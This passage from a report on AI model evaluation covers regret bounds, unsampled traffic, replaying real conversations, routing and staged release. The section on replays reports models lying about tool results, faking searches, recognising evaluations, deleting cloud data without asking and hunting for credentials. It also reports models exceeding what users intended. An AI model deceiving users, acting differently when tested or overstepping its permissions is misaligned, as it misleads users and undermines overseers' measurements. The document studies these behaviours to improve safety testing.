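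Evaluations that used real prompts also had gaps. Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two models' answers, received partial credit on four of the eight aspects. Arena-Hard, a set of prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, received partial credit on one.

The bound can include unmeasured parts of an outcome. Suppose a share w of each request's score should depend on something the test does not measure. That share is unknown even on sampled traffic, so the coverage term becomes

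κ + (1 − κ)w.

With κ at 0.30 and w at 0.10, it rises from 0.30 to 0.37. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that models are not equally good at the unmeasured part, so the omission can affect which one is chosen. In a separate experiment with 180 transcripts, an instruction to help users check answers raised one leading model's rating to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's.

### What the newest usage studies exclude

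Estimates of κ based on published usage data miss any traffic that those data exclude. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated on 26 October 2026, covers ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It includes only individual accounts (Free, Go, Plus and Pro) and excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical use. An earlier release, which ran to December 2025, also left out users who had opted out of model training, users who gave an age under 18 and the content of deleted chats, according to its published methodology.

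Anthropic's June 2026 report covers a wider range of products: its chat service, its Cowork and Claude Code agents, and software that connects directly to its models. It excludes software that reaches the models through other companies' platforms, and many of its results concern only chat and Cowork. Anthropic's newer study, published on 5 November 2026, is based on 207,049 consumer sessions and covers only research use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, data analysis accounts for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, so even among researchers the mix of tasks depends on the product.

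A developer can allow for traffic missing from a usage study if it knows how much is missing. Suppose the study covers a share s of the target population, and the unsampled share within that part is κ₁. Then κ, the unsampled share of the whole population, lies between sκ₁ and sκ₁ + (1 − s). If the study covers 80% of requests and κ₁ is 0.30, κ lies between 0.24 and 0.44.

Using another product's figures can cause much larger errors. The Decoder reported that coding made up 35% of use on Claude.ai in February 2026, and Gizmodo described a 2025 OpenAI study in which programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. A test that represented all coding requests and nothing else would have a κ of about 0.65 for Claude.ai and 0.96 for ChatGPT.

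Even within one product, the measured shares of traffic depend on the sampling method. OpenAI's original study picked one message from each sampled conversation, and the company later switched to sampling all messages equally, which changed some of the reported shares. Long conversations count for more under the newer method. If 10% of conversations were about coding and ran to 20 messages each, while the others ran to 4, coding would account for 36% of messages.

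Timing has a similar effect. Anthropic found that personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A developer whose test excluded personal use would estimate κ at about 0.35 from weekday logs and about 0.39 from a full week, assuming equal traffic each day. Some requests are also seasonal. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, so a sample of May traffic would greatly understate how much a test without tax questions leaves out in mid-April.

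## Sampling live traffic, routing requests and releasing in stages

A developer can lower the regret bound by testing more cases or by leaving less traffic out of the sampling frame. Leaving out less traffic helps far more unless κ is already tiny. The table's baseline is two models, an unsampled share of 10% and 1,000 test cases per model.

| Change | Bound on maximum regret |
|---|---|
| None | 0.112 |
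| Double the cases to 2,000 per model | 0.109 |
| Test an unlimited number of cases | 0.100 |
| Halve κ to 0.05 | 0.063 |

Doubling the cases means grading another 2,000 answers, and it lowers the bound by the same amount as widening the frame from 90% to 90.4% of traffic. With 1,000 cases per model, doubling the cases is better than halving κ only if κ is below about 0.8%. For success-or-failure outcomes, the exact saving from doubling the cases is about 0.001 instead of 0.0036, which strengthens the case for widening coverage.

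### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has widened its frame by taking test cases from its own product. Its July 2026 study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describes a method with five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the present model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
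3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind, and use the share of replies that show it as a forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

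OpenAI compared the replays with an older safety test of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. When the true rate of a category of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold between releases, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the older test in 7 (54%). Three of the older test's six errors concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any of the selected prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. When smaller changes are included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16. The replays look better on both counts, but the evidence is limited.

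Exact rates were harder to forecast. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's June announcement of the method, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. But for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that every category would keep the previous model's rate (p = 0.66). The replays gave the closer forecast in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

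GPT-5.2 lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The replays forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207, a large rise that a forecast based on GPT-5.2's rate would have missed. GPT-5.2 made deliberately false factual claims in 268 of every 100,000 replies. The replays forecast a fall to 127 for GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 322.

These results also overstate the accuracy of OpenAI's release-day forecasts. The company registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release in March 2026. It then improved the simulator and revised the forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts did not significantly outperform either the previous model's rates or the older test.

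The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. OpenAI ran its audit of replayed conversations retrospectively, but the audit would have found the behavior before that release. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been more accurate.

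To find the causes of such errors, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. A gap between the replayed replies and the original ones points to the test environment, for example a search tool that behaves differently in the simulator. OpenAI then compared the replayed replies with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from the GPT-5.2 period to isolate the effect of changing traffic. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched deployment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

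Environment error doesn't shrink when a developer replays more conversations, so it belongs in β, the cap on how far a test can distort the difference between two models. The small effect of changing traffic is reassuring for a routine update. But all four models came from the same series, and a model with a major new ability might attract quite different requests.

Replays seem to make tests harder to recognise. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and evaluations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, including SWE-bench, the figure was at least 98.9%.

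Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's logs, so the study also tested forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in the public WildChat collection. These were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. Choosing the better of two models from the WildChat forecasts was correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Withholding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1 in the categories where the grader normally reads it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

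Strictly, κ is 1 when a test uses WildChat to represent today's ChatGPT, because WildChat could not have included any current request. The results show that such a test can still be informative, but it does not tighten the regret bound. The test may be less informative about other companies' models, since WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's.

### Traffic that the replays leave out

The ChatGPT replays used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded:

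- Temporary Chats
- conversations with file attachments
- traffic from OpenAI's employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- Codex
- the API, through which other companies' software calls the models.

κ is zero for a claim about only the conversations that remain, as long as traffic stays the same, but it includes all the excluded traffic for a claim about the whole deployment. If that traffic makes up 30% of requests and each of two models has 200,000 replies, the sampling term is below 0.001 and the bound is 0.301. Replaying another million conversations would barely lower the bound, while including conversations with attachments could lower it a great deal.

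OpenAI could shrink some of these exclusions, such as the one for attachments, which it attributes to technical limits in its processing. The exclusions that protect users' privacy will probably remain, and κ cannot fall below their share of traffic in any test that relies on reading conversations.

Agent tasks are harder to replay than chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and a developer can't safely let an untested model repeat them on live systems. OpenAI therefore had a second language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 Codex sessions from its own staff. At first, a judge shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network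 services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI has continued to use replays in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. According to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, much of the misbehaviour described in the GPT-5.6 card was observed using this method. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, although such cases remained rare.

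OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol completed the final turn of the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged less serious misbehaviour in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol, but Astra searched for credentials more often.

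The difference between 34 and 73 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but test recognition remains a concern. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check misses any awareness that the models did not write down.

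The sampling frame is also narrow, because it contains only tasks by OpenAI's staff that used at least one tool and whose files OpenAI could reconstruct. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use, because outside traffic differs. The regret bound restricts the conclusion further. Astra's advantage on sampled traffic is 39 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or 0.072 percentage points, so a developer who cared only about avoiding such flags could be certain that Astra is the better model only if κ were below about 0.072%.

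### Keeping unsampled requests on the present model

A developer that can run both models can reduce its regret without testing the new one on more traffic. It sends the kinds of request it sampled to whichever model did better in the test, and keeps sending all other requests to its current model, A.

Let m be A's mean outcome on unsampled traffic. No option can average more than 1 there, so keeping A loses at most 1 − m per request. For two models, the bound becomes

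maximum regret ≤ (1 − κ) × 0.4289/√n + κ(1 − m).

If κ is 0.30 and A succeeds on 97% of unsampled requests, the last term is 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.009, compared with 0.30 for a developer that releases the test winner for everything. In the running example, m is only 0.70, so the term is 0.09. With 400 prompts per model, the full bound falls from 0.315 to 0.105. The developer could hedge by sending 30% of the unsampled requests to B, which would cut the last term from 0.09 to 0.063.

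Routing also makes a better option available. In the running example, it raises the success rate to 77%, from 74.2% for A alone.

Keeping A is the safer choice for unsampled traffic only if m is above one half. If A succeeds on just 20% of those requests, switching them all to B can lower their success rate by at most 20 points, while keeping A could miss an improvement of up to 80 points. Similarly, if a developer's current model rarely succeeds at agent tasks, trying a new model on them can't lower the success rate by much.

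The bound also assumes that the developer can recognise unsampled requests. This is easy when a request arrives through a particular product, has a file attached or comes from an account that has opted out of research. It is much harder for some of Trace2Eval's admission criteria, such as whether a request is a fragment without its context. Suppose the system mistakes a share h of the unsampled requests for sampled ones and sends them to B. In the worst case, A would have succeeded on all of them and B fails on all of them, so the last term of the bound becomes

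κ(1 − m + h).

It rises from 0.009 to 0.024 when κ is 0.30, m is 0.97 and h is 5%. Mistakes in the other direction usually do less harm. If the system wrongly keeps a typical 5% of English chats on A, the developer loses 5% of B's 4-point lead on those chats, or about 0.0014 over all requests.

New uses create a similar problem, since a filter built from last year's logs may not recognise them. Listing the kinds of request that B may handle is therefore safer than listing the kinds it may not, because any request that matches nothing on the list then goes to A. Even so, the old value of m may not hold for new uses. Some conversations will also move from B to A, for instance when a user attaches a file halfway through an English chat. A then has to continue from B's answers, which it never had to do when the developer measured m.

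Finally, the developer has to measure m. If it grades 500 of A's past answers to unsampled requests and 485 are successes, the estimate is 0.97, but the lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.95. Using 0.95 raises the last term from 0.009 to 0.015. The developer may also be unable to read some of the traffic, often for the same reason it could not use that traffic in the test. If unreadable requests make up 10 of the 30 percentage points of unsampled traffic, the last term is at least 0.20 × 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.106, because the developer knows nothing about m on those 10 points.

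Even without a figure for m, routing ensures that requests that stay with A get answers as good as before, however bad B might have been. The developer needs m only to put an upper limit on the improvement those users might be missing. A company replacing a model that people already depend on may reasonably care more about making nobody worse off than about regret.

The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol can block harmless requests, so OpenAI lets people retry a prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and Codex. This is only a partial precedent for automatic routing by test coverage, because the user makes the switch after a safeguard has intervened.

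### Releasing to a random share of users

Traffic that stays with A produces no evidence about B. The developer can get that evidence by releasing B to a small random share of users and comparing their outcomes with everyone else's. Every kind of request that people currently send then has some chance of reaching B. If the release covers every product and the developer can score the outcomes, κ is zero for current traffic.

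Sampling live traffic reduces regret in the running example, where B leads on English chat but trails by 3.2 points overall. With 400 English prompts per model, the empirical success rule picks B about 91% of the time, for a regret of 0.029. With 400 random live requests per model, it picks B about 15% of the time, for a regret of 0.005, and with 1,000 it picks B about 5% of the time, for a regret of 0.0017. These figures are calculated for independent requests, so a developer that assigns whole users to a model should take one request from each user.

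A staged release exposes real users to an untested model. Suppose the product handles a million requests a day and the new model, B, serves 1% of them for a week. If B's success rate is 3.2 percentage points lower than A's, B answers 70,000 requests and fails on about 2,240 that A would have handled. If B's rate is instead 3.2 points higher, sending the other 6.93 million requests to A results in about 222,000 fewer successes. A small first stage therefore gives strong protection against a bad model but forgoes many successes when the new model is good. Raising B's share after a few days without problems limits both losses. This reasoning works for ordinary failures but not for harms so severe that a single case is unacceptable.

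A stage that is too short can mislead even when it includes many users. Wang, Huang and Han (2025), in *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling*, describe a nine-day test of a new search ranking on the Chinese platform WeChat, with 333,870 participants. The ranking favoured content that people had looked at in the previous week. After four days it seemed to increase clicks, but from the fifth day the overall effect was indistinguishable from zero. People who use a service heavily tend to enter a test first, and the new ranking probably suited them better because WeChat had more of their recent activity to use.

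Wang, Huang and Han built a tool that estimates how likely each type of user is to have entered the test so far. It advises against stopping while some types are still largely missing, then reweights the results until the sample resembles the whole user base. In 600 WeChat experiments, it identified 28–37% more of the changes that worked and reduced false alarms by 17–29%.

The first days of a test of AI models give heavy users too much weight if the developer counts every user equally. Heavy users should have more influence if the developer counts every request equally, because they send more requests. In both cases a stage should last at least a full week, since weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic.

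The users who get a model first must also be chosen at random. OpenAI ran a limited preview of GPT-5.6 with partners before releasing it more widely. Such a preview can reveal faults early, but its sampling frame contains only the partners' requests. If the partners are mostly software companies, requests from schools and hospitals still count towards κ.

Even with randomisation, the logs may record one model's failures more completely than the other's. Lin and colleagues warn that differences in how data are collected can look like differences in performance. For example, if B's mistakes are more convincing than A's, users will report fewer of them, and B will look better than it is. The developer should therefore grade a random sample of both models' answers instead of relying on complaints.

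### Dividing tests among kinds of traffic

Once a developer can draw tests from every kind of traffic, it has to decide how many to draw from each. The best division depends on how the developer will use the results.

Suppose the developer can route requests and chooses a model separately for each kind of request. If a kind makes up a share p of traffic and each model gets n tests on it, that kind adds p × 0.4289/√n to the bound. One more test of each model reduces this by an amount proportional to p/n^(3/2). The bound is lowest when this reduction is the same for every kind, which requires n to be proportional to p^(2/3), so a kind with eight times as much traffic gets four times as many tests. Manski and Tetenov derived this rule for groups of patients.

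The table divides 1,000 tests per model among the four kinds of traffic in the running example.

| | Share of traffic | Proportional | Two-thirds power | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 70% | 700 | 554 | 250 |
| Other languages | 15% | 150 | 199 | 250 |
| Requests with files | 10% | 100 | 152 | 250 |
| Agent tasks | 5% | 50 | 95 | 250 |
| Bound on overall regret | | 0.0239 | 0.0230 | 0.0271 |
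| Bound for agent tasks alone | | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.027 |

*Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows that each of these divisions minimises maximum regret for a different goal, if outcomes are normally distributed and equally variable in every group. The two-thirds rule is best when each group gets its own decision and everyone counts equally. Equal numbers are best when the aim is to protect the group that fares worst. Proportional numbers are best when the developer must use the plain average of all the results to choose one model for everybody. In that case, any other division gives some groups too much influence, as happened with the test that contained too many coding prompts.

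Under the two-thirds rule, groups with noisier outcomes get more tests, in proportion to the cube root of the variance of their outcomes. In an AI evaluation, this could mean more tests for kinds of task that a model passes about half the time than for those it nearly always passes.

In the table, the two-thirds rule lowers the overall bound by only about 4%. *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2026) compares choosing which group to sample with taking cases as they arrive, and finds when the gain is larger. Choosing gives no advantage if all groups are the same size. The advantage is greatest when one group dominates and many tiny groups share the rest, and it can grow with the fourth root of the number of groups. For example, if one kind of request makes up 99% of traffic and 10,000 equally rare kinds share the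 last 1%, the two-thirds rule cuts the bound by a factor of about 3.9. However, the test would have to be very large, because every rare kind needs its own cases.

They also proved that adjusting the division as results come in cannot improve the worst case by more than a constant factor. A developer can therefore set its test plan in advance. If it doesn't know the traffic shares, it can estimate them from a sample of incoming requests and then switch to the two-thirds rule. With a large enough budget, this does as well as knowing the shares from the start, up to a constant factor.

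For most developers, testing every kind of traffic matters more than which of these rules they choose. If the developer in the running example tests no agent tasks and has to guess which model handles them better, agent tasks add 0.05 to the bound. Testing one random agent task per model lowers that to 0.021, and testing ten lowers it to 0.007. Taking those ten tests from English chat raises English chat's part of the bound by about 0.0001.

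### When a narrow pilot works better

Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026) challenge the idea that a test should always resemble the target population in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*. They study a sequence common in medicine and education, in which researchers run a small pilot, continue to a larger trial only if the pilot's result is statistically significant, and adopt the treatment only if the larger trial's result is significant too. They ask which people to enrol in the pilot to maximise the expected benefit of the whole sequence.

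A representative sample is best when the pilot budget is large, but enrolling people from a single group is best when the budget is very small. A tiny pilot can pass a significance test only if the effect is large relative to the noise, and including groups where the effect is weaker lowers the average effect. The best group has a large expected effect, is cheap to recruit and gives a good indication of the effect in the whole population.

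The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose a new model is 10 points better on English chat and 2 points better on everything else, so that its overall lead is 7.6 points. The developer can run 100 prompts per model, with success rates near one half, and will continue only if the new model's lead is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The new model passes about 41% of the time in an English-only pilot and about 28% in a representative one. If the developer instead continues whenever the new model scores higher, the figures are 92% and 86%. Most of the representative pilot's disadvantage therefore comes from the significance test. Li and colleagues ask what a researcher should do when a funder or regulator insists on such a test, but they do not defend its use.

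Their result does not support releasing a model after a narrow test alone. If the later trial is large and representative, it will catch most of the harmful treatments approved after a narrow pilot, so it is reasonable to judge the pilot's results optimistically. In the running example, model B would often pass an English-only pilot, and a random release to 1% of users would then show that it is worse overall. Without that later stage, the worse model would go into service whenever it passed the pilot.

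The result also assumes that the researcher has beliefs about how effects vary between groups and maximises the average benefit given those beliefs. Li and colleagues point out that minimax regret leads to very different designs. A developer with good evidence that one kind of traffic predicts the others can save money by testing that kind first. Without such evidence, it has no good way to choose which single group to test.

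## Assumptions that let sampled traffic speak for unsampled traffic

Developers cannot test some traffic, for example because users have opted out of research, and a developer that has to supply a single model cannot route those requests to a different one. If κ is 0.30, the developer then needs a lead of more than 43 percentage points on sampled traffic to certify its choice under worst-case assumptions. The lead has to be this large to cover the possibility that a model wins on English chat and fails every other request. A developer that rules out such a reversal can certify a choice with a much smaller lead, but it has to state how large a reversal it still considers possible.

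### The variation limit and its break-even value

Write a for B's advantage on sampled traffic and a₀ for its advantage on unsampled traffic. B's overall advantage is

(1 − κ)a + κa₀ = a + κ(a₀ − a).

The variation limit, λ (lambda), is an assumed cap on the gap between a₀ and a. If the gap is at most λ in either direction, B's overall advantage lies between

a − κλ and a + κλ.

The developer can certify B if the lower end is above zero, which requires a > κλ.

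Take κ = 0.30 and a tested lead of 5 points. If λ is 0.10, B's overall advantage is between +0.02 and +0.08, so B is the better model. If λ is 0.20, the range runs from −0.01 to +0.11 and the question stays open. The choice holds for every λ below

a/κ = 0.05/0.30 ≈ 0.167.

A is the better model overall only if B's advantage is more than 16.7 points lower on unsampled traffic than on English chat. At that break-even value, A leads by 11.7 points on unsampled traffic.

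The next table gives the break-even value for a 5-point lead at several values of κ.

| Unsampled share κ | Break-even λ | A's lead on unsampled traffic at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.167 | 0.117 |
| 0.58 | 0.086 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |

Hand-written prompts and old public logs, for which κ is strictly 1, belong in the last row. They can support a choice if there is a variation limit and the lead is larger than λ.

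The assumption-free threshold is a special case. B's advantage on unsampled traffic cannot be lower than −1, so it can fall by at most 1 + a. Putting λ = 1 + a into the condition a > κλ gives a > κ/(1 − κ), as before.

One limit for all unsampled traffic is often too crude. A developer might expect B's 5-point lead to carry over fairly well to other languages but have little idea about agent tasks. It could allow B's advantage to be 8 points lower in other languages, 10 points lower on requests with files and 50 points lower on agent tasks. Those kinds make up 15%, 10% and 5% of requests, so the overall advantage can fall by at most

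0.15 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.047.

That is just under 0.05, so the developer can still certify B. Only a drop in B's advantage matters here, because the possibility that B does far better on agent tasks than on chat is no reason to reject it.

In the running example, B leads by 4 points (0.04) on English chat, so the break-even value of λ is 0.133. On the unsampled traffic, B's advantage falls by 0.24, to −0.20. A developer that assumed a λ of 0.10 would certify the worse model, and testing more English prompts would not reveal the mistake.

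A developer should therefore publish the break-even value with its test result, even if it does not defend a particular λ. The value can be calculated from the tested lead and κ alone. Readers who know more about agent tasks or Japanese can then compare 0.167 with their own judgement.

### Sampling error and regret under a variation limit

The tested lead has sampling error, so the break-even value should be based on the lower end of the lead's confidence interval. If the models succeed on 80% and 75% of the test prompts, the one-sided 95% limits give the following values at κ = 0.30.

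| Prompts per model | Lower limit on B's lead | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 4,000 | 0.035 | 0.116 |
| 40,000 | 0.045 | 0.151 |

With 400 prompts, a 5-point lead allows almost no variation. More testing raises the break-even value a great deal at first, but never above 0.167.

The regret bound changes too. Suppose the model that is worse overall trails by d on sampled traffic. It then trails by at most d + κλ overall. If d is positive, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this model wins the test to exp(−nd²), and if d is zero or negative, the loss is at most κλ. Following the same steps as in the original derivation gives, for two models and an outcome range of 1,

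maximum regret ≤ 0.4289/√n + κλ.

With κ = 0.30, λ = 0.10 and 400 prompts per model, the bound is 0.051, compared with 0.315 in the worst case. A tolerance of 0.05 was impossible to meet at this κ in the worst case, but now 460 prompts per model are enough. The sampling term no longer has the factor 1 − κ, because the developer extends the test result, including its sampling error, to all traffic.

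The regret floor for every decision rule falls in proportion to λ. The two-state argument still works if the models tie on sampled traffic and differ by λ on the rest, and it gives a floor of κλ/2, or 0.015 here.

Below the break-even point, the developer can hedge by splitting traffic. If it knows a exactly, the share of traffic for B that minimises maximum regret is

z = 1/2 + a/(2κλ).

With a 5-point lead and a λ of 0.30, B gets 78% of traffic. Maximum regret is then 0.031, compared with 0.040 for releasing B to everyone and 0.140 for keeping A.

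Splitting is unnecessary if sampling error is the larger danger. The cut-off is still about 1.25 standard errors of the tested lead, but κλ replaces κ. With 400 prompts per model and success rates near one half, the developer should deploy the test winner if λ is no more than about 0.15.

The regret bound is an average over all the tests the developer might have run. Opocher describes work by Andrews and Chen that uses a confidence interval to bound the loss from the decision actually taken. With 4,000 prompts per model and a λ of 0.20, B's overall advantage could be as low as 0.035 − 0.060 = −0.025. So if λ is right, the developer can be 95% confident that releasing B loses at most 2.5 points.

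### Limits on outcomes and limits on the advantage

Economists call restrictions of this kind bounded-variation assumptions. In *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper (2018) applied them to gun-carrying laws in Virginia, Maryland and Illinois. Dozens of earlier studies of such laws had not reached a consensus. Manski and Pepper let outcomes vary across states and years within stated limits, whereas a conventional comparison might assume that crime would have changed by the same amount in two states if neither had passed a law.

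Their limits apply to outcomes, which in an AI evaluation would be each model's success rate. If each success rate can differ by at most 10 points between sampled and unsampled traffic, λ is 0.20, because one model could fall by 10 points while the other rises by 10. But both models can do much worse on unsampled traffic and still have the same gap between them, so a direct limit on the advantage is usually tighter and easier to defend.

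Testing several kinds of traffic narrows the range further. Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, show how this works for a government deciding on a policy using results from other countries. Each country's result gives a range for the policy's effect at home, wider for less similar countries, and the true effect must lie within all of these ranges.

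A developer could treat languages in the same way. Suppose B leads by 5 points in English and 8 points in Spanish, and the developer assumes that B's lead in Portuguese is within 10 points of its lead in English and within 6 points of its lead in Spanish. The English result then puts the Portuguese lead between −5 and +15 points, and the Spanish result puts it between +2 and +14. Both limits are met only between +2 and +14, so B is better in Portuguese if the assumptions hold. Testing on more than one kind of traffic can also show that a limit is too tight. If B led by 30 points in Spanish, the two ranges would not overlap, and at least one of the limits would have to be wrong.

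### When users choose whether to join

Sometimes the unsampled requests come from people who could have joined the test but didn't. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) discusses a Chinese company that asked its workers to volunteer for an experiment on working from home. The volunteers randomly selected to work from home became much more productive. But people who expect to work well at home are more likely to volunteer, so the whole workforce might gain less.

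Andrews and Oster's method first reweights the volunteers to match the workforce on measured traits, such as commuting time, and notes how far the estimated effect moves. It then scales that movement up to allow for traits that nobody measured:

total bias ≈ bias from measured traits ÷ share explained.

The measured traits account for some fraction of the covariance between people's reasons for joining and their gains from the treatment, and this fraction is the share explained. If people join based only on the gains they expect, and their expectations are correct, the share explained is the R² from regressing individual gains on the measured traits.

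In an AI version, an opt-in preview might randomly give each volunteer model A or model B. Suppose B leads by 5 points among volunteers and by 4 after reweighting, so the bias from measured traits is 1 point. If those traits explain half of the covariance, the total bias is about 2 points and B's true lead is 3. If they explain only 20%, the total bias is 5 points and B's lead disappears. The developer can publish that 20% as another break-even value.

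When reweighting barely changes the result, the formula gives an estimate of almost no bias unless the share explained is tiny, even if the developer simply measured the wrong traits. The formula is also an approximation for small biases, although it remained reliable in a simulation where unmeasured traits substantially affected who joined.

A stricter condition is that every kind of case in the target population must have some chance of entering the trial, which rules out many AI applications. People who are unlikely to volunteer still meet this condition, but agent tasks that the developer never includes do not. Andrews and Oster also exclude extrapolation to other places and times, because their method assumes the trial population is part of the target population.

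*Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data* (Ek and Zachariah, 2023) bounds the error in estimates of who enters the sample. An analyst uses measured traits to estimate each person's odds of being outside the trial rather than in it, and assumes these odds are wrong by at most a factor of Γ (gamma) in either direction. At Γ = 1 the estimates are exact, and larger values allow for unmeasured factors that affect who takes part.

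This model also has a break-even value. Suppose the developer runs both models on the same 1,000 prompts from volunteers. B alone succeeds on 90 of them, A alone succeeds on 40, and the models tie on the other 870, so B leads by 5 points. In the worst case, the prompts that B wins deserve a weight of only 1/Γ and those that A wins deserve a weight of Γ. B's lead disappears when

90/Γ = 40Γ,

which gives Γ = 1.5. The choice of B therefore holds, apart from sampling error, if no prompt's odds are wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more.

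Ek and Zachariah also suggest a way to judge whether a Γ of 1.5 is large. They remove a measured trait from the model and see how much the estimated odds change. Leaving out age, income or education in one dataset changed the odds by a factor of less than 2. An unmeasured trait with a weaker influence than these would justify a Γ between 1.5 and 2, so a choice that fails at 1.5 is fragile by that standard.

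Their own results concern individual outcomes rather than the average. In one experiment, they could put a useful upper limit on the loss for 95% of the target population when Γ was 1 and for 90% when it was 2. But no finite Γ covers requests that a rule excludes from the test, because their odds of being outside it are infinite.

### Distributional robustness

Another group of methods chooses the option with the best worst-case outcome across all populations within a certain distance of the tested one. The result depends heavily on how the researcher measures distance between populations. *Externally Valid Policy Choice* (Adjaho and Christensen, 2022) illustrates this with an example of cash payments to families whose children attend school. All the children in the trial live one or two miles from school, while 80% of those in a poorer target population live ten miles away.

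Many researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often each kind of case occurs in the two populations. It is infinite here because the trial includes no child who lives ten miles away. An analysis limited to populations within a finite divergence of the trial therefore excludes this one, however large the limit. The same happens when deployment traffic includes agent tasks but the test covers only English chat.

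Adjaho and Christensen instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases have to move to turn one population into the other. It stays finite when the target population contains new kinds of case. If the researcher allows a distance of at most s, the average effect can differ between the trial and the target population by at most s. For a release decision, s has the same role as κλ.

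If outcomes can shift by up to s while people's characteristics stay the same, the worst-case average for every option falls by s, so the ranking of the options doesn't change. If outcomes are bounded, the average cannot fall below the worst possible outcome, so a large shift can produce ties but cannot reverse the ranking.

This result supports following the test if the developer wants the best worst-case outcome, but it doesn't show that the test winner is the better model. Suppose B scores 0.80, A scores 0.75, and s is 0.10. The worst-case averages are 0.70 for B and 0.65 for A, so B still ranks first. But these averages come from different populations. In a population where B drops to 0.70, A may still be at 0.75, and releasing B would have a regret of 0.05. Certifying B as the better model would require a lead of more than 0.10.

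The ranking can change if characteristics shift too and the options treat different people differently. Adjaho and Christensen reanalysed an experiment with business training for small firms run by women in Kenya. The rule that did best on the data used firms' earlier profits to decide which to train, and it covered 98% of them. Some firms near the cut-off gained a great deal from training, so a small change in profits could exclude them. Allowing a shift of 25 Kenyan shillings lowered the rule's worst-case value by more than 100 shillings. The same shift lowers the worst-case value of training every firm by only 25 shillings, because there is no cut-off. Similarly, routing requests by a finely tuned score is more sensitive to small changes than routing them by product or file type.

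Even without such rules, some robust methods can change which option ranks first. Opocher contrasts Adjaho and Christensen's result with Kido's method, which can change the ranking because it applies a separate pessimistic adjustment to the outcomes for each kind of person. A claim that a choice is "robust" therefore means little without a description of the populations considered.

Adjaho and Christensen suggest choosing s by looking at outcomes without the treatment, which researchers can often observe in both populations. Average profits of untrained firms in Kenya rose by about 13 shillings a year. For a decision four years after the experiment, that suggests an s of about 50, slightly less than a third of the training's estimated effect of 157.

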